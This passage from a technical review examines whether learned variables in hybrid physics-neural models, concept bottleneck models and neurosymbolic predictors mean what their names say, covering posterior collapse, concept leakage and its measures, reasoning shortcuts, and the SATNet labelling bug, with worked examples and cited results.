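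Hassaballa and Lazar (2026), in *PE-MHL*, fit the equation first and then penalize any later change to its parameters. They found that without the penalty, the equation and the network came to produce large, opposing outputs that made sense only when added together. With the penalty, the equation kept its original shape. The method assumes that the first fit was right, but for the spring, a first fit over the whole range gives 2.75. Their clearest demonstration used a cubic polynomial instead of a physical law, so it shows that the parameters stay stable, but not that they are physically correct.

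Researchers can rarely check recovered physical parameters against their true values when they use real data. *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements* (2026) reports that a neural residual improved predictions on real vehicle data, but its evidence of accurate parameter recovery comes from simulation, where the researchers knew the true values.

### Networks that only help with inference

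The effect of a neural network in a probabilistic program depends on where it is used. Finding the hidden causes of an observation can take a very long time, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of variables. A developer can speed this up, without changing the hand-written program, by training a network on cases the program generates until it can guess the causes of a new one.

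The clinic program from earlier shows why this is fairly safe. It gives a patient a 10% chance of pneumonia, and a reading of 38.5 °C should raise that to 86%. Suppose a poorly trained network guesses 50%. The developer can draw many guesses z from the network and weight each one by

w = p(z) p(x|z) / q(z|x)

where p comes from the program, x is the temperature, and q is the probability that the network gave to the guess. The reading is one standard deviation from the average with pneumonia and three from the average without it. The weights are therefore in the ratio 0.1 × e^(−1/2) to 0.9 × e^(−9/2), or about 6.07 to 1. Half the guesses are "pneumonia", so their share of the total weight is 6.07/7.07, which is the correct 86%.

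This correction, known as importance sampling, has limits. If the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.001, about 37% of runs of 1,000 guesses will contain no guess of "pneumonia" and will give an estimate of zero. More guesses solve that problem, unless the network gives the true cause a probability of exactly zero. But the developer always has a fixed target to correct towards, because the written program defines what `pneumonia` means.

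### Networks inside the model

That target is no longer fixed when a network replaces a line of the program. In the x-ray version of the clinic, a network takes the value of `pneumonia` and some unnamed random numbers and draws an image. Suppose the developer trains it on unlabelled x-rays, 10% of which show pneumonia. The network could learn to draw cloudy lungs whenever `pneumonia` is 1, as intended, or it could ignore the variable and use the random numbers to draw cloudy lungs 10% of the time. Both versions produce the same mix of images, so they fit the training data equally well. In the second version, an x-ray provides no information about `pneumonia`, so the probability that `pneumonia` is 1 stays at 10% for every patient.

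Researchers call this posterior collapse, because the posterior (the probability after seeing the data) equals the prior (the probability before). It often occurs in variational autoencoders, which pair a network that infers hidden variables from data with a network that generates data from them. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that a hidden variable z collapses if and only if the probability of the data, p(x|z), is the same for every value of z. This follows from Bayes' rule, because the posterior is proportional to p(z)p(x|z) and can equal p(z) only if p(x|z) does not vary with z.

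The result attributes the problem to the model and the data rather than the training procedure. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with 5,000 points in two well-separated clusters and a model that combines a two-valued variable for the cluster with a fully flexible network. One best-fitting solution assigns a cluster to each value, but another fits equally well by producing the whole distribution from either value, so the variable has no effect. The problem also occurs without neural networks. In a classical linear model, they raised the noise until the data contained almost no information about the hidden variables, and the posterior collapsed even with an accurate sampling method. A large network increases the risk because it can produce both clusters without using the variable, which a simpler generator might be unable to do.

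Their remedy is to build the generator from one-to-one functions, so that each value of the hidden variable must produce a different distribution of data. On a set of Yahoo texts, an ordinary model used none of its hidden variables and had a test log-likelihood of −519.7. The one-to-one version used 80% of them and scored −519.5. The two models fitted the data almost equally well, so a developer can't detect collapse from the fit alone. The remedy requires extra computation, which can grow with the square of the number of parameters.

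It also doesn't ensure that a variable's name matches what it represents. Suppose 10% of the patients had their x-rays taken lying down. The network could use `pneumonia` to record the patient's position and use the unnamed numbers to represent the disease. The images would have the right mix and the variable would affect them, but its name would be wrong. Wang and colleagues accept that their models as a whole may still not be identifiable. X-rays labelled with the diagnosis would rule out both failures in the clinic example, if the network fits the labelled data well.

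### Equations inside a generative model

Takeishi and Kalousis (2021), in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*, measured how far an equation's parameter can drift when the equation is combined with neural networks in a generative model. They simulated pendulums with friction and an outside force, but included only the gravity term in the equation. One network infers the pendulum's frequency from its motion, another adds a correction inside the equation, and a third reshapes the equation's solution. The table gives the average errors over 20 runs. In one test case, the true frequency was about 2.15.

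| Model | Error in the reconstructed motion | Error in the frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Equation alone | 1.55 | 0.232 |
| Equation and networks, no penalties | 0.370 | 1.04 |
| Equation and networks, with penalties | 0.363 | 0.229 |

The hybrids with and without penalties reconstruct the motion almost equally well, but the error in the variable named after the frequency is more than four times as large without penalties. Unlike in the chemical simulation of Yin and colleagues, adding an unpenalized network made the estimate of this variable far less accurate than fitting the equation alone. The extra network that reshapes the solution probably contributes, since it can turn the motion of a pendulum with the wrong frequency into something close to the right motion. The penalties reduced the frequency error only to the level obtained by fitting the equation alone.

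One penalty keeps the full model's output close to what the equation would produce without the networks. Two others use the equation to generate labelled examples. The computer simulates pendulums of known frequency, and the inference network learns to recover those frequencies. The first penalty mattered most on the pendulum, where dropping it raised the frequency error to 0.889. One of the other two mattered most in a second simulation, of heat that spreads and drifts. A developer therefore can't assume that the penalty that worked on one system will be enough on the next.

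These penalties help in experiments, but that doesn't prove the hybrids are identifiable. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026) finds that nobody had established whether they are, or tested them with the usual measures of identifiability. The known proofs for ordinary generative models often need an observed label for each example, and it is unclear what that label would be when the unknown is a continuous physical quantity. The paper proposes meta-learning (training across many related tasks) as a solution.

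Even a well-trained hybrid can give wrong parameters on unfamiliar inputs. Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation*, tested APHYNITY and the model of Takeishi and Kalousis on systems whose physical parameters lay outside the training range. The equations still held, but the networks that inferred the parameters had not been trained on such cases, and their estimates became very inaccurate. Because the failure was in the inference, the researchers could use the model itself to generate new training data. They froze the equation and its learned correction, used them to simulate systems with a wider range of parameters, and retrained the inference network on the results. In some cases, this cut the test error by a factor of about 100.

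The researchers also used existing videos of a real double pendulum, training on the slow swings near the end of each recording and testing on the fast ones at the start. Retraining reduced APHYNITY's error in the initial speeds by up to half. The method relies on the learned correction staying accurate outside its training range, which the researchers say they cannot prove in general. If the correction is wrong there, the inference network will learn the wrong parameters from the simulated examples.

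### Programs that a language model writes

A network can also write a probabilistic program and take no part in running it. Suppose a language model turns a doctor's notes into the two-line clinic program but sets the rate of pneumonia at 0.01 instead of 0.1. For a patient with a temperature of 38.5 °C, the program returns 36% instead of 86%. The doctor can find the mistake by reading one line, and correcting that line corrects every later answer. If the same mistake were spread across the weights of an image generator, she would have no such line to read. In a program of several hundred lines she might well miss it, and a plausible variable name could make her less likely to look.

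Even in readable code, a variable's name can stop matching what it represents once someone fits the program's numbers to data. Suppose that 10% of patients have pneumonia, another 10% have flu with the same fevers, and the program has no line for flu. Fitting the program to a large set of temperatures raises the rate of `pneumonia` to 20%, because 20% of patients have these fevers. For a patient at 38.5 °C, the program then returns a 93% chance of pneumonia, while the real chance is about 47%. Fitting has changed the variable's meaning to "pneumonia or flu" without any neural network.

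## Experiments on concept bottleneck models

Full concept labels, like those in the bird experiments of Koh and colleagues, remove much of the freedom that made the driving extractor unreliable, but they don't limit what other information a variable's value can carry. The amount of extra information depends heavily on how developers train the extractor and the inference layer.

### Three ways to train the two parts

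Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In independent training, the extractor learns from images and concept labels, while the inference layer learns separately from the true concept labels and the answers. The two parts meet only when training is over. In sequential training, the extractor learns in the same way, but the inference layer then learns from the extractor's outputs instead of the true labels. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimizing

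λ × (concept loss) + (answer loss)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary black box.

Suppose a model must classify birds as male or female, with both sexes equally common, and its only concept, `black_wing`, is unrelated to sex. If the extractor gives 0.99 for every black wing and 0.01 for every other wing, the inference layer can only guess, and the answer loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose instead that the extractor gives 0.99 and 0.01 for males but 0.97 and 0.03 for females. It still classifies every wing correctly, and the average concept loss rises only from 0.010 to 0.020. A small neural network can infer the bird's sex from this difference, which brings the answer loss close to zero. Joint training therefore favours this encoding unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 68. If a birder then sets `black_wing` to exactly 1 or 0, the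 information about sex disappears, and the model is right only half the time.

Independent training prevents this because the inference layer is trained only on 0s and 1s, so it doesn't learn to use the decimals. Sequential training prevents it only partly. The extractor isn't trained to encode extra information in its scores, but they still vary with whatever makes a wing easy or hard to recognize, and the inference layer can learn to use that variation.

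Independent training lowers accuracy, however. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained bird models that pass on probabilities. The models got 70.8% of species right with joint training but 63.9% with independent training.

### The experiments of 2021

Two groups showed in 2021 that trained models do behave this way. Mahinpei and colleagues found that when concepts are probabilities or unbounded scores, the inference layer can use what they reveal about other concepts or the answer, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026). Margeloiu and colleagues compared the training schemes and found, according to Galliamov and colleagues, that joint and sequential training tended to put extra information about the input into the concepts. Independent training came closest to the intended design.

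Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to an output. Under all three schemes, the concepts often did not depend on the part of the image they were named after. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found much the same in newer models. They measured the share of each concept's saliency that fell inside the region annotators had marked for it. On birds, the share was between 22% and 68%, depending on the model and how they computed the map. On two datasets of object parts, many of them small, it never exceeded 23%.

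Saliency maps are blurry, so a low share could partly reflect the method. Alshami and colleagues ran a second test without them, using synthetic pictures of birds with one attribute changed to one the species doesn't normally have. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is worse than chance, although most of them got 95% or 96% of concepts right on ordinary photographs. Apparently the extractors largely recognize the species and fill in its usual attributes, a possibility that the majority-vote labels of Koh and colleagues left open. High concept accuracy on familiar species is therefore weak evidence that a variable passes the fit test.

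### Measuring the extra information

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* defines two scores. Write c_i for the true value of concept i, ĉ_i for the model's value, y for the answer and H for entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable. The concepts-task leakage score is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

The score is the information that the model's value for a concept gives about the answer beyond what the true concept gives, as a share of the total information in the answer. For `black_wing`, the true concept gives no information about the bird's sex and the model's coded value gives all of it, so the score is 1 even though concept accuracy is 100%.

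The interconcept leakage score applies the same idea to pairs of concepts:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

The researchers give the example of a cancer model whose value for a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) also contains information about its stage (how far it has spread). The two are correlated in patients, but doctors define and use them separately, so the value a doctor reads as the grade should not also reflect the stage.

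In one experiment, the researchers trained two models on pictures of coloured 3D shapes, one with λ at 0.1 and the other with λ at 0.01. Both models' accuracy on concepts and on answers rounded to 1.000. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concept values with the true ones, the first model's answer accuracy stayed at 100%, but the second's fell to about 33%. The second model's concepts were already correct, so the replacement had only rounded their values to whole numbers. Both leakage scores clearly distinguished the two models, even though their original accuracy was the same.

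Across eight datasets, the correlation between the concepts-task score and the accuracy lost through interventions ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score accounts for about 25% to 70% of the variation in that loss among models. The score can help a developer choose λ, but finding out whether corrections work still requires testing some.

A low score can also be misleading because it is an average over concepts. Suppose there are 40 concepts and 158 equally common classes, so identifying the class takes log₂ 158, or 7.3 bits. If each concept's value carries a different 0.18 bits of surplus information, the 40 values together identify the class completely, yet the score is only 1/40, or 0.025. With 112 concepts, a score of 0.009 would be enough. The more concepts there are, the less each one has to leak to reveal the class, and the harder it is to tell the average from zero.

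Information can also be split between concepts so that neither score registers it. Suppose that the decimals of `black_wing` and `long_tail` each vary at random, but match for males and differ for females. Neither value alone says anything about sex or about the other value, so both scores are zero, while the pair gives the answer away. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a measure that can detect this, because it takes all the concepts together:

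I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

To estimate leakage, they train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's values. The estimate is how much better the second classifier does. They tested this method on synthetic data with leakage set at 30 different levels, and in nearly all settings the estimate fell as the real leakage fell. However, the estimate depends on the choice of classifier, and on the smallest datasets it was sometimes negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the steadiest results.

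Other measures of leakage are based on which concepts a model uses. Debole and colleagues rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, then predict the answer from only the weakest few. If the model's values predict it better than the true ones, information has leaked into them. Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure how much irrelevant concepts contribute to a decision. They report that models can reach state-of-the-art accuracy on common datasets using relevant concepts alone. However, a relevant concept's value can also be contaminated, so a model with no irrelevant contributions could still fail the purity test.

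None of these measures can replace the path test. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a concepts-task score of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for an energy-based one. The energy-based model has a much better score, but it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so it did not need leaked information.

### What makes leakage worse

The code in the `black_wing` example helped only because no concept described the bird's sex. Missing concepts are among the best-documented causes of leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* reports an experiment in which the researchers removed concepts from five datasets, keeping 22 of 112 for birds and 10 of 18 for skin lesions, and trained models at three values of λ. Leakage rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and λ, and raising λ did not reliably prevent it.

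The clearest case comes from Alshami and colleagues. One of their datasets, PartImageNet, has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, which name parts that many classes share. A classifier given the true concepts gets only about 12% of the classes right. The table compares hard models, which pass on only 0s and 1s, with soft models, which pass on probabilities, scores or vectors.

| Dataset | Hard models | Soft models | Standard network |
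|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

On PartImageNet, the true concepts allow a task accuracy of 12%. The soft models exceed this by about 60 percentage points while getting 98% or 99% of the concepts right. Nearly all of their predictive performance therefore depends on information that the concept names don't describe. A developer who looked only at the usual two figures, concept accuracy and task accuracy, would see an excellent model and no sign of this dependence.

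Models that pass on concept values as unbounded scores leaked more than models that pass them on as probabilities, even at their best settings. This may be partly because scores spread out probabilities near 0 and 1. The probabilities 0.99 and 0.97 become scores of about 4.6 and 3.5, which the next layer can tell apart more easily. A low λ also increases leakage, as it did with the 3D shapes, but with a very high λ, leakage rose again on some datasets or the model failed to learn the task.

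The researchers found that an inference layer that is too simple can increase leakage, even though a more flexible layer can decode more complicated messages. They altered three tasks so that a weighted sum of the concepts would no longer give the right answer, and kept the linear layer. Leakage went up in seven of nine comparisons. If the layer can't combine the concepts in the right way, the extractor can do the combining and put the result in the concept values. This may explain why Koh and colleagues found that interventions helped less with a linear layer.

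One of the altered tasks is flawed as evidence, though. As printed, it amounts to "concept 3, and also concept 1 or concept 2", which a weighted sum can solve because the answer is yes when c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ is at least 3. The 69% accuracy reported for a linear layer on the true concepts must therefore have a cause other than the layer being linear, which leaves two tasks as clean evidence.

### Remedies and what they cost

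The simplest way to reduce leakage is to use hard models, which pass on only 0s and 1s. In the experiments of Alshami and colleagues, these models had almost no measurable leakage. They lost little or no accuracy on birds but more than 60 points on PartImageNet, because the soft models had depended on leakage there. The loss of accuracy is therefore a fair indication of how incomplete the concept list is.

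Makonnen and colleagues note that Mahinpei and colleagues found some leakage even in models with hard values, though it was weaker. If the answers help to train the extractor, it can encode information by getting selected concepts wrong, but every such error lowers concept accuracy, which makes it easier to notice. Combining hard values with independent training prevents this kind of leakage.

Other developers keep soft values and penalize extra information. Galliamov and colleagues add a penalty on I(X;C), the total information that the concept layer holds about the image. They tested it on several kinds of concept model. Accuracy rose for all of them on birds, by 0.4 to 4.7 percentage points, changed by −1.3 to +0.3 points on a set of animal photographs, and rose by 5 to 6 points on a third dataset. They also report less leakage and more reliable interventions. The penalty may improve accuracy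 because it discourages the extractor from memorizing details of the training images. But even a `black_wing` variable with no leakage holds information about the image, so the penalty discourages both wanted and unwanted information, and the concept loss has to preserve the wanted part.

Almudévar and colleagues penalize only the unwanted part, I(Z;X|C), separately for each concept. They pull the score towards 3 when the concept is true and towards −3 when it is false, and add random noise to it during training. Every black wing then has the same target, and the noise masks small differences in the score. Because the targets are fixed, a birder who corrects the wing colour to black can set the score to 3 instead of using percentiles of the training scores.

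Alshami and colleagues tested this method alongside others. On birds, it had the highest species accuracy, at 74%, but it got only 72% of concepts right, while the others got 95% or 96%. On PartImageNet, its accuracy was 72%, six times what the true concepts allow, so the penalty cannot have kept out most of the extra information there. A stronger penalty might have done so, but it would presumably have removed much of that accuracy too.

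Developers can also put the extra information in a separate residual channel, as in the side-channel models that Debot and Marra studied and in some language models with a concept layer. The named values are then less likely to encode information unrelated to their concepts. But the model visibly fails the path test, and it may make its predictions without using the concepts at all.

Concept embedding models give each concept two long vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". The extractor computes both from the image, and the inference layer receives a mix of the two, weighted by the concept's predicted probability. Training compares that probability with the concept label but does not directly limit what the vectors contain. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* reports that the accuracy of these models hardly changed when developers removed up to 90% of the bird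 concepts.

These models often respond well to interventions, but the researchers warn that this can be a result of how they are trained. During training, a predicted concept is sometimes replaced with the true one, so the extractor can learn to put more information about the answer into whichever vector matches the truth. When an expert later chooses the correct value, the model receives that vector and its accuracy rises, even if the concept itself contributed little. The researchers found this effect on the bird dataset and one synthetic dataset, but not on the other three. Good intervention results are therefore hard to interpret in a model that passes on vectors.

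### The case for letting some information through

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers have been wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody knows in advance every concept a task will need. A model that uses only the listed concepts will therefore be inaccurate. He cites user studies in which people were reluctant to give up accuracy for interpretability. On this view, researchers should aim to control leakage.

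He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, requires the extra content R to supply all the information about the answer that the concepts leave out, or I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The second, localization, requires a concept's information about the answer to stay in the part of the representation that an intervention changes. To encourage this, he adds an intervention loss, which is the answer loss when every concept is replaced with its true value. The model then has to use the true concepts well and get the rest of the information from elsewhere.

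His main example keeps 22 bird concepts and adds 500 unnamed neurons. With the intervention loss, this model got the species right 73.3% of the time, against 47.6% for an independently trained model with the same 22 concepts and no extra neurons. Its concept values ranked images almost equally well (93.7% against 93.9%, where 50% is chance). Of the five values with the largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 were the same in both models, about the same overlap as between two independently trained models that differ only in their random starting point. Without the intervention loss, the average was only 2.0.

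On these figures the model does well on the fit test. It fails the path test, since some 26 points of its accuracy depend on unnamed neurons. Its purity is uncertain, because neither ranking accuracy nor the size of the weights shows what else the 22 values contain. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. But an independently trained model with hard concepts predicts only from its 22 concepts, so they account for its answer, including its mistakes, even though they can't account for the bird's species. An auditor may need that explanation, even if a birdwatcher would prefer the extra 26 points of accuracy.

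His proposal has the most to offer on the intervention test, but later work found a gap there. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. Suppose, for example, that the answer is whether a bird has black wings. The extractor gets this wrong in 5% of photographs, an unnamed neuron is 1 in exactly those cases, and the inference layer reverses its answer whenever the neuron is 1. The model is always right. But if a birder corrects the wing colour in one of the 5%, the inference layer still reverses its answer, which is now wrong. Both conditions hold here, because the neuron adds no information about the answer once the true concept is known, and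 the concept value determines the answer once the neuron is known.

Espinosa Zarlenga had cautioned that the two conditions can't guarantee useful interventions, which also depend on the inference layer. His intervention loss would penalize this model, since correcting its only concept makes it worse. With many concepts, however, the loss covers only the case where someone has corrected all of them, while a radiologist or a birder will usually correct a few.

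Verghese and colleagues tested such partial corrections on models that identify bird species. They drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained models with a residual channel on each list, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average loss at any point was higher than before the first correction. With the intervention loss alone, 91.2% of the orders were harmful. Adding a second loss, which penalizes the model whenever one more correction makes its answer worse, reduced the share to 51.4%. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

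The harm was common but mostly slight. The average loss peaked at 0.0054 above its starting level with the intervention loss alone, and at 0.0004 above it with both losses. These figures average over many photographs, so they could hide a few cases in which a correction did serious damage. Harm also increased as the concept lists became less complete, so it is greatest in the situations where Espinosa Zarlenga recommends leakage.

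*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes the narrower position that well-controlled information about the answer can be useful when concepts are missing, but leakage between concepts is always undesirable. A residual channel fits this position better than contaminated concept values do, because the user can at least see that unnamed information is present and measure how often it changes the answer.

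### Labels from a model instead of a person

Few datasets come with 112 labels per image, so developers increasingly get concept labels from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. Many use CLIP, which turns an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores how well they match. A developer can use the score for "black wings" directly as the concept value or train an extractor to reproduce it. Other developers ask a model whether the concept is present and use its yes-or-no answers as labels. Developers often generate the list of concepts with a language model too, and some of those concepts are irrelevant or not visible in an image.

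To examine the labels separately from the vocabulary, Debole and colleagues gave several of these systems the concept lists that human annotators had used on three datasets. On some tasks, the models' labels still differed noticeably from the experts'. Many of the resulting systems predicted the right answer from poor concepts, and concept quality was only weakly linked to accuracy overall. In one of their illustrations, a model wrongly detects a necktie and uses it to classify a celebrity as male, so its explanation is false even if its answer is correct.

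A developer can find the worst of these errors with a small set of human labels. Labelling 100 images is enough to estimate a concept's accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, and the developer can then relabel or drop the concepts that do badly. Replacing every machine label with a human one should improve the fit between a variable and its name, but it won't necessarily make the variable's values purer. The PartImageNet models had human labels for every concept and predicted nearly all of them correctly, yet most of their accuracy still came from something other than those concepts.

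Similarity scores also leak because they preserve more of the image embedding as the list of concepts grows. Suppose an embedding z has 512 numbers. The score for a concept is essentially a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights that come from the phrase. A list of 512 concepts gives the scores s = Vz, where each row of V holds the weights for one phrase. If the rows are linearly independent, V has an inverse, and the scores determine the whole embedding. Any linear classifier u·z on the embedding then has an exact equivalent on the scores, w·s, with w = (Vᵀ)⁻¹u. This is true whatever the phrases mean, and would be true even if the rows of V were random vectors.

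*Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a linear classifier can separate the classes using the embeddings, it can very probably still do so using random concepts, once the number of concepts is of the same order as the number of embedding dimensions. Beyond that point, high accuracy is no evidence that the concepts' names matter. The paper proposes a tree of small decisions, each with its own few concepts. Random concepts would work in a tree with m decision points only if there were about m times as many of them.

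In a related experiment, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels have no connection with the images, so a model that depends on what its concepts mean should do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. One popular design that takes its labels from CLIP still leaked strongly, because its inference layer read the class from the continuous scores. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

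These results complicate the usual advice to add concepts until the list is complete. If the concept values are hard and accurate, a longer list leaves less for unnamed information to contribute. If they are similarity scores, each new phrase also gives the inference layer another measurement of the embedding. A sparse inference layer, which uses only a few concepts for each class, limits this effect because the scores for a handful of random phrases aren't enough to reconstruct the embedding's 512 numbers. Comparing the model with one that uses the same number of random phrases would show how much of the accuracy comes from the concepts' meanings.

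## Experiments on neurosymbolic predictors and neural module networks

The theory of reasoning shortcuts does not determine how often training a neurosymbolic predictor produces them. In small tests where researchers could check every concept, training produced shortcuts in most runs unless the researchers changed the network or supplied more information.

### Digit addition and XOR

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of predictor. DeepProbLog passes the network's concept probabilities to a logic program, much as in the car example. The semantic loss method trains a network to predict concepts and answers together and penalizes combinations that break the rule. Logic tensor networks replace true and false with degrees of truth.

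One task was to add two handwritten digits. The other was a three-bit version of XOR, where the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. The training data covered every combination. The researchers trained models until they had 30 of each kind with nearly perfect answers, then checked the concepts the models had learned. On XOR, every model had learned a shortcut. On addition, the share of models that had learned one was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the semantic loss and 100% for logic tensor networks.

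Poor image recognition can't explain the XOR result, because the network received the true bits as input and only had to pass them on. Marconato, Teso and Passerini ran a similar test in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, adding a second network that had to recover the original bits from the concepts. It succeeded, but the concepts were still wrong.

The share of shortcuts fell to zero on both tasks when the network had to process each digit or bit separately. The two-digit XOR models of van Krieken and colleagues also read digits one at a time, but they often learned to read 0 as 1 and 1 as 0. That swap doesn't affect the XOR of two digits, but with three bits it changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so a network that treats all three alike can't make the swap without getting the answers wrong.

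Separate processing did not help when the training data had gaps. Marconato and colleagues trained models on addition using only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight made of even digits and eight of odd ones. They measured F1, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. DeepProbLog scored 85.1% on the sums and 0.1% on the digits. The other two methods scored at least 98% on the sums and at most 0.3% on the digits. Random guessing would score about 10% on the digits, so these networks consistently assigned the wrong values.

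### Driving scenes

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks with known shortcuts and the true concept values needed to detect them. In one task, Kand-Logic, a network must decide whether several pictures of coloured shapes all follow the same pattern. The network can confuse colour with shape when either would give the right answer. Another task uses computer-generated traffic scenes, with rules that determine from about 20 concepts which actions are permitted, such as stopping or turning left.

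The researchers also tested an ordinary network and CLIP, the image-and-text model from the previous section, neither of which has a built-in rule. They used a probe called TCAV to estimate which concepts these two models had learned. TCAV looks for directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to a concept. The concept bottleneck model received a few concept labels. Each cell gives the F1 score for answers, then the score for concepts.

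| Model | Even and odd digits | Kand-Logic | Traffic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 |
| Logic tensor network | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 |
| CLIP | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 |

DeepProbLog's low digit score partly reflects what the researchers call concept collapse, where a model uses only some of the available concept values. DeepProbLog used about four of the ten digits on average. The bottleneck model had the best concepts on every task, but its answers were poor on the two harder tasks. The researchers attribute this to its linear inference layer, which was too simple for those tasks' rules.

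The researchers also used the traffic scenes to test the imagined case of an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. When they switched to the ambulance's rules and kept the learned concepts, DeepProbLog's answer score fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and the logic tensor network's fell from 0.82 to 0.72. Concept errors that had not affected decisions under the original rules now led to wrong ones.

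The gap also appears on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam images with 16,082 training examples, 21 concepts and four actions. Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog scored 71.4% on actions and 39.4% on concepts. Training it with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the action score to 68.2%. A developer who compared only action scores would choose the model with the lower concept score.

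Shortcuts don't account for all the remaining concept errors. An extractor trained only on concept labels, not on actions, still scored 60.3% on concepts. Some of the labels are also poor. In many images where the car may turn left, annotators marked the concepts that permit the turn as absent.

### SATNet and the accidental labels

SATNet, introduced in 2019, learns its own rules as well as its concepts. Its inference layer searches for true-or-false values that satisfy as many logical clauses as possible, and training adjusts the clauses. The paper that introduced SATNet reported that it could learn Sudoku from pictures. After training on 9,000 puzzles with handwritten digits, it solved 63.2% of new ones. The paper gave 74.8% as the highest achievable score, because a digit reader with 99.2% accuracy reads all of a puzzle's given digits correctly only that often (0.992^36.2, for an average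 of 36.2 given digits).

In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023, though the work dates from 2020), Chang, Flokas and colleagues found that the training code had accidentally been supplying digit labels. The loss compared all 81 cells with the completed puzzle, including the cells that were already filled in. This is harmless when the puzzle is given as symbols, because SATNet copies those cells unchanged. But if the puzzle is given as pictures, the value in a filled cell is the network's prediction of the digit, so the comparison trains the network on the correct label.

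After the researchers removed the filled cells from the loss, SATNet solved none of the picture puzzles, including those it had trained on. It still solved 97.6% of new puzzles given as symbols, so the logic layer worked. Even with the accidental labels, eight of ten runs failed completely, and average test accuracy was 11.9%. In the two successful runs, the network first learned to recognise digits from the labels, and the logic layer started solving puzzles only after that.

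SATNet's failure differs from a reasoning shortcut, because without the accidental labels its answers were wrong too. But people had taken its correct answers as evidence that it had learned the digits from the puzzles alone. In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) later reached full accuracy without those labels by first training the network on the images with self-supervision, which needs no human labels.

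### Neural module networks

A neural module network assembles a program for each question from a fixed set of named modules. For "Are there three dogs?", it might use `find` to give each region of a photograph a probability of showing a dog, and `count` to turn those probabilities into a number. People choose the modules' names and how they can connect, but each module learns what to compute mainly from the final answers.

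In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the modules performed the operations they were named for. They used NLVR2, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs, and DROP, where the task is to answer questions about paragraphs of text. The modules' intermediate outputs differed from what people would expect from their names, even though the models answered well. The program's layout was therefore not a reliable explanation of how the model reached its answer.

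A flexible module can hide another module's mistakes. Suppose a photograph shows three dogs and `find` gives each a probability of only 0.2. If `count` simply adds the probabilities, it returns 0.6, and training on that error pushes the values from `find` higher. If `count` is a neural network, it can instead learn to return 3 when the probabilities add up to 0.6. The answer is then right, but a person looking at the output of `find` would conclude that there were probably no dogs.

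A module can also receive information too early. Modern language networks represent each word using the whole sentence, so the representation of "dogs" that `find` receives may already contain the rest of the question. Subramanian and colleagues tried word representations without this context, simpler counting modules, and extra training on what the modules should output. These changes made the modules' behavior match their names much more closely, with little loss of accuracy.

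### What the remedies achieved

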